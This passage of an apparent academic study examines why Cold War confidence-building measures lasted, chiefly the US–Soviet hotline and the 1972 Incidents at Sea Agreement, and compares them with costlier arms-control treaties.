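Simon and Simon start from a puzzle. If other channels had overtaken the hotline by the late 1960s, it is odd that leaders went on using it. Their answer is that picking up the line tells the other leader something. A leader who does so invites the other to behave, for the time being, as if the two trusted each other. They call this "altercasting", a term from sociology for trying to change another person's role by changing one's own. They expect it to work under three conditions:

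- Both leaders regard the situation as a crisis.
- The messages stay private and pass only between the two leaders.
- The leaders do not already have enough personal trust to manage without the line.

The 1967 exchanges give them some support. In his letter of 27 May, Kosygin had blamed Johnson in advance for anything Israel might do. In his hotline message of 5 June, he wrote of a duty shared by all the great powers, and Johnson's reply used much the same words. Kosygin later told Egypt's ambassador that Johnson had personally given his word that American forces were not involved. Brezhnev's return to the hotline in 1973 also fits, because Nixon's press conference had just made Brezhnev less confident that their other correspondence would stay private.

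A war had broken out between Kosygin's letter and his first hotline message, and that alone could explain a change of tone. In 2017, Simon and Simon thought the message of 5 June lacked urgency and was probably a diversion, but in 2020 they treated it as a sincere move towards trust. The text does not show which reading is right, and a theory that depends on what leaders meant is hard to test on messages this ambiguous. Simon and Simon also chose two crises that ended peacefully, which they defend as a way to begin research, and they do not claim that the hotline was the only reason for the outcome.

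Miller regards the hotline as "simply a conduit" that can calm or inflame a crisis depending on what leaders send through it, and as an insurance policy worth having even if nobody needs it for years. This view fits the record better because it accounts for Kosygin's threat and Kissinger's pressure as well as the *Liberty* incident.

The insurance argument is hard to disprove, though, because if the line goes unused, one can always say that no emergency arose. Miller gives reason to doubt that the line would have worked in every emergency. He cites a Harvard group that warned in 1983 that the hotline might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange", and Ball reached a similar conclusion eight years later. For most of the Cold War, then, the line protected against a misunderstanding before a war, but gave much less protection once a war had begun and leaders needed to stop it,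 which was the case Thomas Schelling cared about.

### Carter's six messages to Brezhnev

President Jimmy Carter, who took office in 1977, used the hotline in ways that broke the conditions for trust. Simon and Simon (2024), in *Emotion norm violations in small communities*, count six contacts between Carter and Brezhnev and at least ten messages. Carter began all six contacts, and none concerned a crisis likely to lead to nuclear war between the superpowers.

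**Carter's six contacts with Brezhnev**

| Carter's first message | Subject | Brezhnev's response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 1977 | Talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons | Replied through ordinary diplomatic channels |
| 5 October 1978 | Civil war in Lebanon | Replied warmly the next day and offered to cooperate |
| 17 February 1979 | China's attack on Vietnam | Told Carter to address his appeal to China |
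| 25 September 1979 | A Soviet brigade in Cuba | Refused to discuss removing it |
| 29 December 1979 | The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Rejected Carter's demands the same day |
| 3 December 1980 | Unrest in Poland | Did not reply |

The first message shocked the Soviet leadership, which privately asked Carter not to use the line for such things again. Because the request wasn't made to impress the public, it is some evidence that Moscow valued the hotline. In 1967 Kosygin had been content to treat the line as a convenience, but ten years later Moscow wanted to keep it for emergencies.

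The Afghan exchange was the angriest. Carter called the invasion "a clear threat to peace", demanded a prompt withdrawal and warned that relations would suffer everywhere. By his own account, it was the toughest message of his presidency. Brezhnev answered that the invasion was a matter for the Soviet Union and Afghanistan, and asked whether Carter had consulted Moscow before massing warships near Iran. Carter then went on television and called the reply false. The hotline survived this crisis only in the sense that messages still got through. Neither man changed his policy, and it is difficult to see what good the hotline did.

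Simon and Simon focus more on why Brezhnev answered. They report that his government no longer trusted anything Carter told it by the spring of 1978 and had given up on him by late 1979. Yet Brezhnev replied to every message until December 1980, when Carter had already lost the election. They infer that he put up with Carter to protect the hotline for later crises and presidents.

The timing fits, but the documents do not fully support the inference. Writing a reply took Brezhnev very little effort, and he may have wanted to put his own case. He may have ignored Carter in December 1980 simply because a departing president could do nothing for him. Simon and Simon's own account relies on Carter having become irrelevant by then, so the snub alone cannot show that Brezhnev had been protecting the line. If they are right about his motive, Brezhnev was willing to put up with some irritation to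 keep the hotline working, which is more than the sceptic would expect but still a small sacrifice.

### The 1984 upgrade

In April 1983, after Congress asked for a study, the US Defense Department recommended adding a facsimile machine to the hotline, creating a direct line between the US and Soviet militaries, and setting up faster data links between each government and its embassy in the other's capital. President Ronald Reagan endorsed all three proposals in May.

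The hotline talks continued while the talks on long-range nuclear weapons stopped for a year. An American negotiator recalls that break in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. In July 1984 the Soviet Union accepted the facsimile machine, but Thacher reports that it would not discuss the other two links.

A defender could see the upgrade as two hostile governments taking trouble to repair a weakness. The old teletype could not send a map, and it took nearly eight minutes to print a 500-word message, which was longer than any sent in 1967. That delay would hardly have mattered in the Six-Day War, when Kosygin and Johnson spent hours drafting and deliberating, but it could have mattered a great deal after an accidental missile launch, the case Thacher has in mind. The upgrade therefore suggests that officials took this kind of emergency seriously even though it had never happened.

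A sceptic would say that the Soviet Union accepted only the least demanding of three proposals. The agreement created purely technical duties, and Reagan called it "a modest but positive step" when he announced it (Reagan Library, 1984). On this view, agreeing to buy office equipment did not commit Moscow to anything while the serious talks were suspended.

The two links that Moscow turned down were also communication lines, and neither would have limited any weapons. If being cheap and undemanding were enough to secure agreement, Moscow should have accepted them too. Thacher mentions suggestions that it did not want to appear to be easing tensions while the United States was deploying new missiles in Europe, and that it disliked a line between the militaries. A sceptic can reasonably reply that the links were therefore politically demanding, but must then explain why improving the hotline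 in the same tense year was not equally so. One plausible answer is that Moscow already valued the hotline enough to accept some embarrassment for it.

Thacher goes too far when he argues that upgrades made despite political tension show the hotline's "deterrent effect". The upgrades are evidence that both governments wanted a working hotline, but they don't show that it ever prevented a war.

### Would other channels have done the same work?

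Most of the known hotline messages could probably have been sent another way without harm. Simon and Simon (2020) find that, with one exception, leaders used the hotline when both had a faster channel available. Nixon and Brezhnev sent nearly three-quarters of their messages in October 1973 by other means. None of Carter's six messages needed an emergency line, and a diplomat could have delivered Kosygin's opening message of 5 June 1967 that afternoon without harm.

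The hotline's use on two days in June 1967 is stronger evidence that it helped. On 8 June it got Johnson's explanation to Kosygin before the embassies did, while American forces were on the move. On 10 June the leaders answered each other several times in one morning, whereas in October 1962 a letter from Khrushchev had taken about half a day to reach Kennedy. Ambassadors probably could not have kept up that pace, because Moscow's links with its diplomats in New York were still slow in 1967, as the muddle of 6 June had shown. The war might have ended the same way without the hotline, since Israel was about to stop, but Johnson and Kosygin would have spent more of the day guessing at each other's intentions while a Soviet threat was outstanding.

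So the hotline made little difference in most of the episodes when leaders used it, but it may have made an important difference on those two days. Its effect was marginal if we simply count episodes, though not clearly marginal if either of those days carried even a small risk of war between nuclear powers.

Soviet records could reduce the uncertainty, but few are open. The Politburo filed its decisions without the arguments behind them, some papers may no longer exist, and Soviet leaders sometimes wrote documents with later readers in mind. Simon and Simon acknowledge that they often had to judge Soviet behaviour from Western sources. On the American side, two of Carter's messages are missing from the available files, and Thacher noted in 1990 that the number of times leaders had used the line was classified. The known episodes may therefore not be typical.

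Nobody outside Moscow yet knows whether Kosygin was ready to send troops on 10 June, or whether Brezhnev really answered Carter for the hotline's sake. The case that the hotline prevented a misunderstanding over the *Liberty* rests mainly on how Soviet commanders would have interpreted the American movements if Johnson's message had not come first, and researchers have no Soviet record of what those commanders were thinking.

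## Testing the naval rules: what they forbade, what changed at sea and why the talks continued

The hotline required almost nothing of leaders, but the Incidents at Sea Agreement gave captains and pilots specific instructions. It is therefore easier to work out what each navy gave up under the agreement and whether its ships behaved differently afterwards.

### What captains and pilots had to stop doing

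In the 1960s Soviet ships harassed American carrier groups by aiming weapons at them, firing flares, blinding officers with searchlights and manoeuvring dangerously while planes were taking off. American jets flew low over Soviet ships, and Admiral Gorshkov complained that American warplanes shadowed Soviet cargo ships to intimidate them. Winkler describes the conduct of both sides in a paper for the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the US Navy in 1972, admitted that "it took two to play the game", although the United States always blamed the Russians in its official statements.

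The international collision regulations already prohibited some of this, but a captain could exploit them. An aircraft carrier usually has to hold a steady course into the wind to launch its planes. A ship with the right of way could keep coming and force the carrier to choose between turning aside and risking a collision.

The 1972 agreement barred captains from using the regulations in this way. The naval analyst Stanley Weeks summarises its ten articles in Goldblat (1992), *Maritime Security*. Captains had to avoid disrupting the other side's formations and stay out of the way of ships launching aircraft or taking on supplies. Ships watching the other fleet had to avoid endangering it. Crews could no longer point guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, shine searchlights on their bridges, or drop objects in their path. Article IV, quoted in Ross's *The Japan-China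 Maritime and Air Communication Mechanism*, required pilots to use "the greatest caution and prudence" near the other side's ships and aircraft. Pilots could not make mock attacks or perform dangerous aerobatics over ships.

Each side also had to give three to five days' notice of gunnery practice and other activities that might endanger shipping or aircraft. It did so through the notices that all sailors and airmen receive.

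In 1974 the two navies agreed on a special list of signals for encounters at close range. A ship first sends the group YV1 to show that the next signal comes from this list rather than the international code book. It can then warn, for example, that it is about to launch aircraft or that a submarine is exercising nearby. Crews sent these signals mainly by flag and flashing light until 1987, when the two sides added a voice radio channel.

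The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), a standing order to the fleet, explains how complaints work. A ship reports a possible violation at once so that the Navy can soon raise it with the Russian naval attaché. The order distinguishes this from a diplomatic protest, which would go through diplomats. Within fifteen working days, the ship's commanders must also send a detailed written report with a chronology, charts and, preferably, narrated video, which the order calls "by far the most convincing evidence of a violation". A captain who crowds another ship can therefore expect to be filmed. The same reporting rules apply when the Russians accuse an American ship. Admirals from both sides then go through the cases at the annual review.

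The agreement ran for three years at a time, and either government could easily leave by giving six months' notice. Staying in was even easier, because the agreement renewed automatically if neither government acted.

### What the negotiators left out

The main dispute in the talks was over the Soviet delegation's demand that the agreement state how close ships and aircraft could come to each other. According to Weeks's chapter in Goldblat, the delegation particularly disliked American reconnaissance flights over Soviet ships and the sonobuoys (floating listening devices) that American aircraft dropped to find submarines. The Americans refused to accept fixed distances because they wanted to come close enough to identify ships and gather intelligence. Winkler's paper adds two other reasons. Naval intelligence thought a distance rule would favour Moscow, because American warships admitted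 visitors at hundreds of foreign ports while Soviet ships were much harder to inspect. Officials also worried about setting a precedent for negotiations on the law of the sea.

Moscow dropped its demand for fixed distances in May 1972 in return for a promise that a committee would reconsider it. It raised the demand again at later reviews but never won it. In 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, who chaired the Russian parliament's defence committee, was still complaining that the agreement set no minimum distance, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

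Moscow's retreat was a real concession, which the sceptical reading does not predict. But it left American intelligence-gathering largely untouched, which partly fits that reading. To reach agreement, the two sides settled for a rule that ships should stay "well clear" of each other, which captains in a confrontation can interpret differently. Near the end of the Cold War, a Soviet ship fired a shell near an American aircraft, and the Soviet side apologised. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apologize for Firing Shell Near U.S. Plane* notes that the agreement did not bar the close pass the American pilot had been making.

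The rules also cover submarines only on the surface. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this gap to American insistence, but Weeks reports that the Soviet delegation readily agreed, to the Americans' relief. Both navies wanted their submarines to stay hidden, and a submerged submarine that signals its intentions gives away its position. Neither side seems to have given up anything in the bargaining over this omission, unlike in the argument about distance.

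The agreement also did not apply in territorial waters, the strip of sea that belongs to the coastal state. Each navy therefore remained free to follow and photograph the other fleet, hide its submarines, and sail wherever it believed it had a legal right to go.

Each navy gave up harassment, which had some value, at least to Moscow. Winkler's paper says the Soviet fleet used it to show displeasure at Western ships in the Baltic, the Black Sea and the Sea of Japan. In more distant waters, Soviet leaders hoped that challenging the American fleet would impress non-aligned countries. Steve Kime, a former American naval attaché in Moscow, suggested to Winkler that an agreement could give the Soviet navy the credibility it had previously sought by harassing American ships. If so, Moscow gave up a useful tactic but gained recognition in a safer way. This was a modest sacrifice, but a larger one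 than the hotline required.

### Why both governments wanted rules

Redden and Saunders rank the fear of escalation first among the motives for the agreement. The other two they identify are the growing similarity of the two sides' surveillance and the easing of relations in the early 1970s, known as détente.

Redden and Saunders trace the fear of escalation to a shift in clashes from the air to the sea. Before 1960 most clashes involved aircraft, and by one account more than 200 American airmen died in them. But Redden and Saunders think these clashes were unlikely to start a wider war. They involved a few planes in known places, with controllers on the ground directing the pilots, so governments had time to think. At sea, a collision could draw in nearby ships before either government understood what had happened. In 1970 the Soviet exercise Okean 70 sent more than 200 vessels to sea in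 several parts of the world, which showed how crowded such an encounter might be.

Surveillance had also become less one-sided. Early in the Cold War the United States had bases around the Soviet Union and could watch Soviet forces much more easily than the Soviet Union could watch American ones. By the late 1960s Soviet intelligence ships and long-range aircraft regularly operated off both American coasts. They were as vulnerable to harassment as their American counterparts, so each government could protect its own intelligence ships and aircraft by leaving the other's alone.

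Détente helps explain why the two sides signed in 1972, but not why they stayed in the agreement after relations soured. Relations were strained at times even during the talks. On 8 May 1972, President Nixon announced that the United States was mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The visiting Soviet naval delegation watched the announcement on television at John Warner's home, and the two sides initialled the agreement nine days later. The delegation could have gone home but stayed, though Moscow may have been protecting the coming summit more than the naval rules.

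The Soviet navy also worried about its own captains. At a reception in Leningrad during the first round of talks, in October 1971, Captain Robert Congdon, an American delegate, met a young Soviet commander who was so nervous that his hands shook. The senior officer who was interpreting took Congdon aside and explained that the fleet had grown very fast, and that the navy had chosen to promote young officers who knew the new weapons instead of retraining older men from the coastal fleet. Some ships now had captains in their early thirties, and the navy feared that they lacked the maturity and skill to avoid trouble.

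Congdon told this story to Winkler about twenty years later, and Redden and Saunders rely on Winkler's account, so the evidence comes from a single witness. But the story fits the Soviet demand for fixed distances. An inexperienced captain would find it easier to keep a fixed distance than to judge what "well clear" means.

Winkler also considers the Soviet merchant fleet, which grew from two million deadweight tons at the end of the Second World War to more than thirteen million at the start of the 1970s. The Soviet navy could not protect all these ships from American interference, but the 1973 protocol gave them some protection by extending the ban on mock attacks to non-military ships.

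A popular but weaker explanation is that Moscow accepted talks in November 1970 because the British aircraft carrier *Ark Royal* had collided with a Soviet destroyer the day before, killing Soviet sailors. Winkler doubts the connection, because no government bureaucracy reacts that quickly.

### Whether incidents fell

Supporters of the agreement usually say that incidents fell after 1972. In a 1985 article, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a "quiet success" for arms control. According to FAS, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said the same year that incidents were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". The figures are less clear than these statements, because counts differ in what they include.

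Official American papers that Winkler collected record 24 significant incidents with the Soviet fleet in 1965 and 33 in 1966. Bogart (2018) describes a much longer list from Winkler's later book in *Book Review*. A third count, which Weeks reports, covers 1972 to 1989 and is by William Durch of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute.

**Counts of incidents before and after the agreement**

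| Source of the count | Period | Result | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| American papers collected by Winkler | 1965 and 1966 | 24 and 33 | Incidents with the Soviet fleet that officials considered significant |
| Winkler's book, according to Bogart | 1945–1972 | About 250 | Hostile encounters at sea and in the air, including some with Soviet allies |
| Winkler's book, according to Bogart | 1972–2016 | More than 300 | Reportable incidents with Soviet, Russian and Chinese forces |
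| Durch, according to Goldblat | 1972–1989 | Low until 1977, a peak in the late 1970s, a steady fall from 1986 | American–Soviet incidents at sea |

Winkler's two lists average about nine encounters a year before the agreement and seven a year after it, but neither average is a good guide to the agreement's effect. The earlier list covers two decades in which the Soviet fleet mostly stayed near home, so its average understates how bad the mid-1960s were. The later list includes encounters with China, which was not a party to the agreement. The agreement also gave officers a reason to report lesser incidents, since they could raise them at the next review, and this extra reporting could obscure a real fall in dangerous behaviour.

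Weeks argues in a chapter in Goldblat that the two fleets met far more often after 1972, as the Soviet navy spread across the oceans and the Americans operated closer to Soviet waters in the 1980s. If so, the risk in each encounter fell further than the number of incidents did. The difference can't be calculated because nobody has published a count of the encounters that went smoothly.

### Whether the agreement caused the change

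Incidents had already fallen before the agreement was signed, which makes it harder to credit the agreement with reducing them. Redden and Saunders report a marked drop from late 1968 through 1969, while Moscow was ignoring the American invitation to talk, and attribute it partly to Washington's expressions of concern. Evidently the two navies could restrain their captains without a signed agreement.

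But this restraint ended in 1970, when incidents rose again, beginning with Okean 70. Soviet warships and American destroyers had serious collisions in April 1970 and in October 1971, when the talks began. By Durch's count, incidents stayed low for about five years after the agreement, so it may have helped sustain restraint more than it helped create it.

Détente could also explain those five quiet years. Durch's figures roughly follow the state of US-Soviet relations, with more incidents after 1977 and fewer once Mikhail Gorbachev was in power. The match isn't exact, because incidents peaked in the late 1970s while relations were at their worst in 1983 and 1984. But the annual figures alone can't separate the effect of the rules from that of friendlier governments.

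The best evidence that the rules worked when they mattered most comes from comparing two similar crises. During the Six-Day War of June 1967, Soviet warships interfered with the operations of the American carrier *America*. During the October war of 1973, nearly 100 Soviet ships operated near the American fleet in the Mediterranean, more than ever before, and American forces were on higher alert. Yet the fleets largely kept out of each other's way, and Weeks reports various minor incidents but surprisingly few serious ones. Two cases are not many, however, and leaders in 1973 may have given special orders to avoid trouble.

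Submarines offer another comparison because they were subject to the same political changes but not to the rules. In 1992 a spokesman for Russia's Northern Fleet said that submarine collisions had happened almost every year from 1967 to 1986. If that is right, collisions did not become rare after 1972, though they should have if better relations alone had calmed both navies. The comparison is rough because it rests on one spokesman's remark and because submarines can collide simply by failing to detect each other.

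Three weeks after the 1983 review, Lehman told a press conference that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets had also complained about how American fighters approached their bombers during exercises, and Lehman said that the US Navy had changed its procedures. Winkler quotes both remarks. Lehman was building up the American fleet to compete with the Soviet one, so he had little reason to flatter Moscow, though he had reason to praise his own navy's diplomacy. His second remark is more useful because it concerns a change the Americans made to their own conduct.

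The agreement also changed what happened after an incident. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Washington made two diplomatic protests, and Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested that the government consider letting the Navy fire on ships that challenged it this way. After 1972 such complaints went automatically to naval officers, and Weeks finds that they caused less public controversy. The new procedure would have reduced the danger even if the number of collisions had stayed the same.

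Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is more critical of the agreement. In the summary of a talk for the Wilson Center, *Beyond Competition*, Zhang argues from American records that both governments wanted to reduce incidents only in ways that suited their other military aims, and that the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation". The quarrel over fixed distances supports the first point. The second is a limited criticism, because the agreement was never meant to end the rivalry, and a confrontation in which officers argue over a film at a meeting is safer than one in which they steer at each other.

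### The USS *Harlan County* and the proposed delay of 1980

In the spring of 1980 the US Navy sent a landing ship, the USS *Harlan County*, to the Barents Sea to watch Soviet forces practise hunting submarines. The Soviet navy protected its missile submarines in these waters and did not want the American ship there. The Americans alleged that Soviet forces violated the agreement six times between 11 and 18 April, and protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. Two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April.

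The annual review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Because of the invasion of Afghanistan, Pentagon civilians had already considered postponing it or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the Navy, was now considering a delay too. On 29 April Vice Admiral S. R. Foley recommended that the Pentagon approve a ninety-day postponement if Hayward wanted one.

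According to Winkler, the legal adviser M. J. Cifrino gave two reasons for going ahead with the review meeting. If the United States did not, Moscow might accuse it of breaching the agreement and insist on renegotiating. The review also existed to deal with violations, so a series of violations was a reason to hold it. Cifrino won the argument, and two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow discussing the *Harlan County*.

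This episode is one of the most useful for the dispute about why the measures survived. Officials had two grievances against Moscow and an easy way to protest, but they decided privately that the meeting was worth more than the protest. Cifrino's first argument also implies that Washington had something to lose, since any renegotiation would presumably have reopened the question of fixed distances, on which the Americans had got their way in 1972. A sceptic can fairly answer that attending a meeting took little effort, and that officials were mainly avoiding a legal argument.

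The incidents themselves are less encouraging. If the American account is right, Soviet crews broke the rules repeatedly over more than two weeks, even after a complaint to the attaché. They did so close to home and against a ship sent to spy on an exercise, where harassment was most valuable to Moscow. Fear of criticism at a meeting in May was not enough to prevent it.

### The search for the airliner, 1983

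Moscow had another strong reason to obstruct the Americans in September 1983, when American and Japanese ships were searching for the wreckage of the Korean airliner. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, who took part in many of the reviews, called the Soviet harassment of the search "a very severe challenge to the agreement". Foley, who by then commanded the US Pacific Fleet, said the harassment stopped after the Americans protested.

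If the protest was the cause, the agreement restrained the Soviet navy when interference was tempting and relations were very poor. But the evidence comes from American officers' memories, and Soviet commanders may have had other reasons to hold back. Kurth also found the Soviet delegation unusually conciliatory at the next review, in May 1984. In Winkler's account, the Soviet officers discussed their conduct openly and did everything they could to preserve the agreement.

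In November 1983 a Soviet frigate collided with the American destroyer *Fife* in the Arabian Sea, reportedly after disrupting flights from a carrier. Early in 1984 the Soviet carrier *Minsk* fired flares at an American frigate, hitting the ship and narrowly missing its captain. Weeks, in Goldblat's collection, mentions both incidents but concludes that the major ones after 1972 fell outside the agreement. These two do not support that conclusion, because the agreement forbade both disrupting a carrier's flights and firing flares at another ship.

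The rules did not end dangerous harassment, even among surface ships. But the two navies had a way to complain about it and a meeting at which the Soviet side was willing to admit fault.

### The missed review of 1985

A year later, after Major Nicholson's death in East Germany, Weinberger cut off all contacts between the two countries' armed forces, at first including the naval review meeting, according to Weeks. The Soviet delegation then stayed away because of cuts to the social programme, but the two navies met later in the year, without some of the usual events.

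It was odd for the Soviets to stay away over receptions, because the Americans had been trimming the entertainment for years. The Soviet delegation toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 it saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in the Virginia suburbs. The Soviet navy had put up with this format, which Winkler calls "saltines and seltzer". The difference in 1985 was probably that Washington announced the cuts as a punishment, so attending would have meant accepting the punishment in public.

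Both governments let a quarrel unrelated to ships delay the annual review, which is evidence against the idea that the review was too useful to interrupt. But neither gave notice of withdrawal, and both resumed talks within months. In Durch's count, incidents fell steadily from the following year, so the delay did no obvious lasting harm. The rules could evidently survive for a while without the review, so it seems less essential than its participants believed.

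### The Black Sea collisions, 1988

The clearest limit of the agreement appeared on 12 February 1988, when the American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* sailed into waters off the Soviet Black Sea coast that Moscow claimed as its own. The Americans wanted to assert the right of innocent passage, which allows foreign ships to cross a state's territorial waters if they do nothing threatening there. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reports that the President had to approve each American voyage into the Black Sea and the Navy normally made at least one a year.

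A Soviet ship warned the Americans by radio: "I am authorized to strike your ship with one of ours." The *Caron* replied that it was engaged in innocent passage. When neither American ship changed course, a Soviet frigate scraped the side of the *Yorktown* and a smaller vessel scraped the *Caron*.

Both crews were carrying out their governments' policies, and the Soviet ship had announced the collision beforehand, so the cause was not a misread signal or a young captain losing his nerve. The 1972 agreement did not apply because it covered only the high seas. Even if it had applied, it could not easily have helped, because the two governments disagreed about who had a right to be there, and rules about how to pass safely do not settle that question.

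Lawyers and diplomats settled the dispute instead. In September 1989 the Soviet Union accepted that warships have a right of innocent passage, and the United States said it would no longer need to demonstrate that right in that part of the Black Sea. That June, the two countries' military chiefs had also signed an agreement on dangerous military activities, which covers accidental entry into the other side's territory. According to the U.S. Navy, the negotiators modeled it on the 1972 agreement, so the naval rules were useful as an example even where they did not apply.

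### Safety, low cost or the navies' own interest

The agreement survived legally largely because it required little of its parties. Neither navy had given up the activities it valued most, and a government that did nothing remained a party. But light obligations alone do not explain why governments adopt such rules. Britain could have had an agreement with equally light obligations after the *Ark Royal* collision killed Soviet sailors in 1970, yet it did not sign one with Moscow until 1986. Light obligations also do not explain why Moscow dropped its demand for fixed distances to get an agreement.

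Concern for safety better explains how the two navies used the rules. Each had expensive ships and vulnerable spies to protect, and each changed some of its practices after the other complained. The calm in the Mediterranean in October 1973 is what one would expect if officers took the danger seriously. The events of 1980 and early 1984 show that crews or their superiors sometimes put driving an opponent away ahead of safety.

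The third explanation is that the navies liked the meetings. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, thought the Americans saw the agreement as technical, while the Soviet navy saw it as political. The Soviet navy was the only branch of the Soviet armed forces that dealt directly with its American counterpart, which gave it prestige at home, where it had long ranked below the other services. In 1980 its officers kept reminding their guests that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. It therefore had reason to be conciliatory in 1984, whatever it thought about the risk of war.

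The Americans also worked to keep the meetings professional. Before the first review in 1973, Vice Admiral John Weinel told the American delegation not to boast or look for secrets, and to accept that the Russians might be right. Ross writes that in later reviews either side could admit fault over a particular manoeuvre, whereas American talks with China often turn into arguments about sovereignty.

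This explanation does not fit the American side well, however. In 1980 the US Navy's leaders considered a delay, while a civilian lawyer argued for going ahead. In 1985 the roles were reversed, and the Navy objected when the civilian leadership interfered. The Soviet navy was enthusiastic, but its delegation still did not get to Washington on time that year. Naval officers could keep the discussions friendly, but their governments decided whether they could meet.

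The three explanations can all be true, and prestige may have helped safety by giving Soviet admirals a reason to discipline their captains. The reviews outlasted the Soviet Union and continued when relations collapsed again after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. American law then restricted military cooperation with Moscow, but the two navies held their review at Newport in 2017 and in Moscow in 2018. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) describes the Moscow meeting as a professional discussion of encounters between ships and aircraft.

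The sceptic's strongest evidence is that whenever the rules might have interfered with something a navy badly wanted to do, such as hiding a submarine or flying close to a warship, at least one side kept that activity out of the agreement. The two governments therefore seldom had to choose between the agreement and an important military aim. They came closest to that choice in the Barents Sea in 1980 and during the search for the airliner in 1983. Soviet ships broke the rules both times, but in 1983, by the American account, they later stopped.

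## Comparing them with agreements that failed and costly ones that lasted

The hotline and the naval rules were both fairly cheap and lasted, but two cases are too few to show that they lasted because they were cheap. If low cost was the reason, costlier agreements between the same governments should have broken down in the same crises, and other cheap measures should have survived. The United States and the Soviet Union made enough other agreements, and turned down enough proposals, for a rough check.

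### Which cases count

The comparison covers security arrangements between the United States and the Soviet Union that either side formally proposed, or that were in force, between 1955 and 1991. The period starts with President Dwight Eisenhower's proposal that each country let the other photograph its territory from the air, and ends with the dissolution of the Soviet Union. Proposals that were never accepted are included because a list of signed agreements would leave out many of the failures. The sixteen cases are among the better documented ones, not a complete list. An asterisk marks five more that are later or involve other countries, and the counts at the end of this section exclude them.

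An agreement counts as costly if at least one side had to give up a weapon, an activity or a secret that it wanted. The test is what governments wanted when they signed or refused, because a treaty that lasted tends to look easy in hindsight. An arrangement "lasted" if both sides largely kept to it through at least one crisis that halted other cooperation, even if it ended later. It "lapsed" if it stopped working or ended in a quarrel.

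**Security arrangements by cost and fate**

| Arrangement | Cost | Fate | Reason for the placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | Low | Lasted | Leaders could ignore it, and it still works. |
| Nuclear accidents agreement (1971) | Low | Lasted | It requires little beyond warnings. |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | Low | Lasted | The navies gave up harassment but kept surveillance and hidden submarines. |
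| Prevention of Nuclear War agreement (1973) | Low | Lasted | It contains a general promise to consult and has no end date. |
| Notice of missile launches (1988) | Low | Lasted | Each side announces launches that the other could usually detect anyway. |
| Notice of major strategic exercises (1989) | Low | Lasted | It requires advance warning and does not restrict the exercise. |
| Military and embassy links (1983) | Low | Never agreed | Moscow refused to discuss them, although they limited no weapons. |
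| Notice of naval exercises (1986–89) | Low | Never agreed | Washington refused, although most of its exercises were no secret. |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | High | Lasted | Both sides gave up tests in the atmosphere that their militaries wanted. |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | High | Lasted until 2002 | Both sides had missile defences under way. |
| SALT II limits (1979) | High | Lasted until 1986 | Both sides retired weapons to stay within limits on launchers. |
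| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | High | Lasted until 2019 | Both sides destroyed a whole class of missiles. |
| START I (1991) | High | Lasted until 2009 | It required deep cuts and inspections, and expired on schedule. |
| Aerial photography proposal (1955) | High | Never agreed | Moscow would have lost much of its secrecy. |
| Indian Ocean naval limits (1977–78) | High | Never agreed | Washington came to want the forces that a freeze would have ruled out. |
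| Limits on naval exercises and zones (1957–89) | High | Never agreed | The American fleet would have lost much more freedom than the Soviet one. |
| Inter-Korean hotlines (from 1971)* | Low | Lapsed repeatedly | North Korea cut them in political quarrels. |
| US–China maritime safety talks (from 1998)* | Low | Lapsed in 2022, later resumed | China cancelled meetings over Taiwan. |
| US–China defence telephone link (2008)* | Low | Lapsed in crises | Chinese officials did not take American calls. |
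| START II (1993)* | High | Lapsed | It never took effect, and Russia renounced it in 2002. |
| New START (2010)* | High | Lapsed in 2026 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired three years later. |

### Costly agreements that outlasted crises

In August 1963, about six weeks after the hotline memorandum, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The militaries on both sides wanted the banned tests. The Soviet Union had exploded the largest bomb ever built in October 1961, and in 1962 the United States had used high-altitude explosions to study their effects on missiles and radar. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only on condition that underground testing continued at full strength and that the country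 stayed ready to resume the banned tests. Neither superpower tested in the atmosphere again, even after the invasion of Afghanistan.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each side to two sites defended against missiles, and a protocol cut this to one in 1974. The treaty constrained the United States more after President Reagan announced a programme in 1983 to defend the whole country. His officials argued for a looser reading of the treaty that would have allowed more tests in space, but Congress refused to pay for tests that the traditional reading did not allow. The Soviet Union cheated by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. It admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down.

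SALT II is the most surprising of these cases, because it never became binding. President Carter and Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, which never took place. Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but in 1982 he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he decided to retire an older missile submarine so that a new one could go to sea without breaking a limit. He gave up the policy in May 1986, accusing the Soviet Union of violations, and that November the United States exceeded one of the ceilings. By then the two sides had largely kept to the limits for about seven years, through the worst of the crises that the hotline and the naval rules survived.

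So an arrangement could demand significant concessions and still survive a Cold War crisis. This counts against the simplest version of the sceptic's case, but not against Downs and colleagues, who expect deeper agreements to last if cheating is punished heavily enough. Reagan threatened that kind of punishment when he made US restraint conditional on equal Soviet restraint. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite and build more if the other did.

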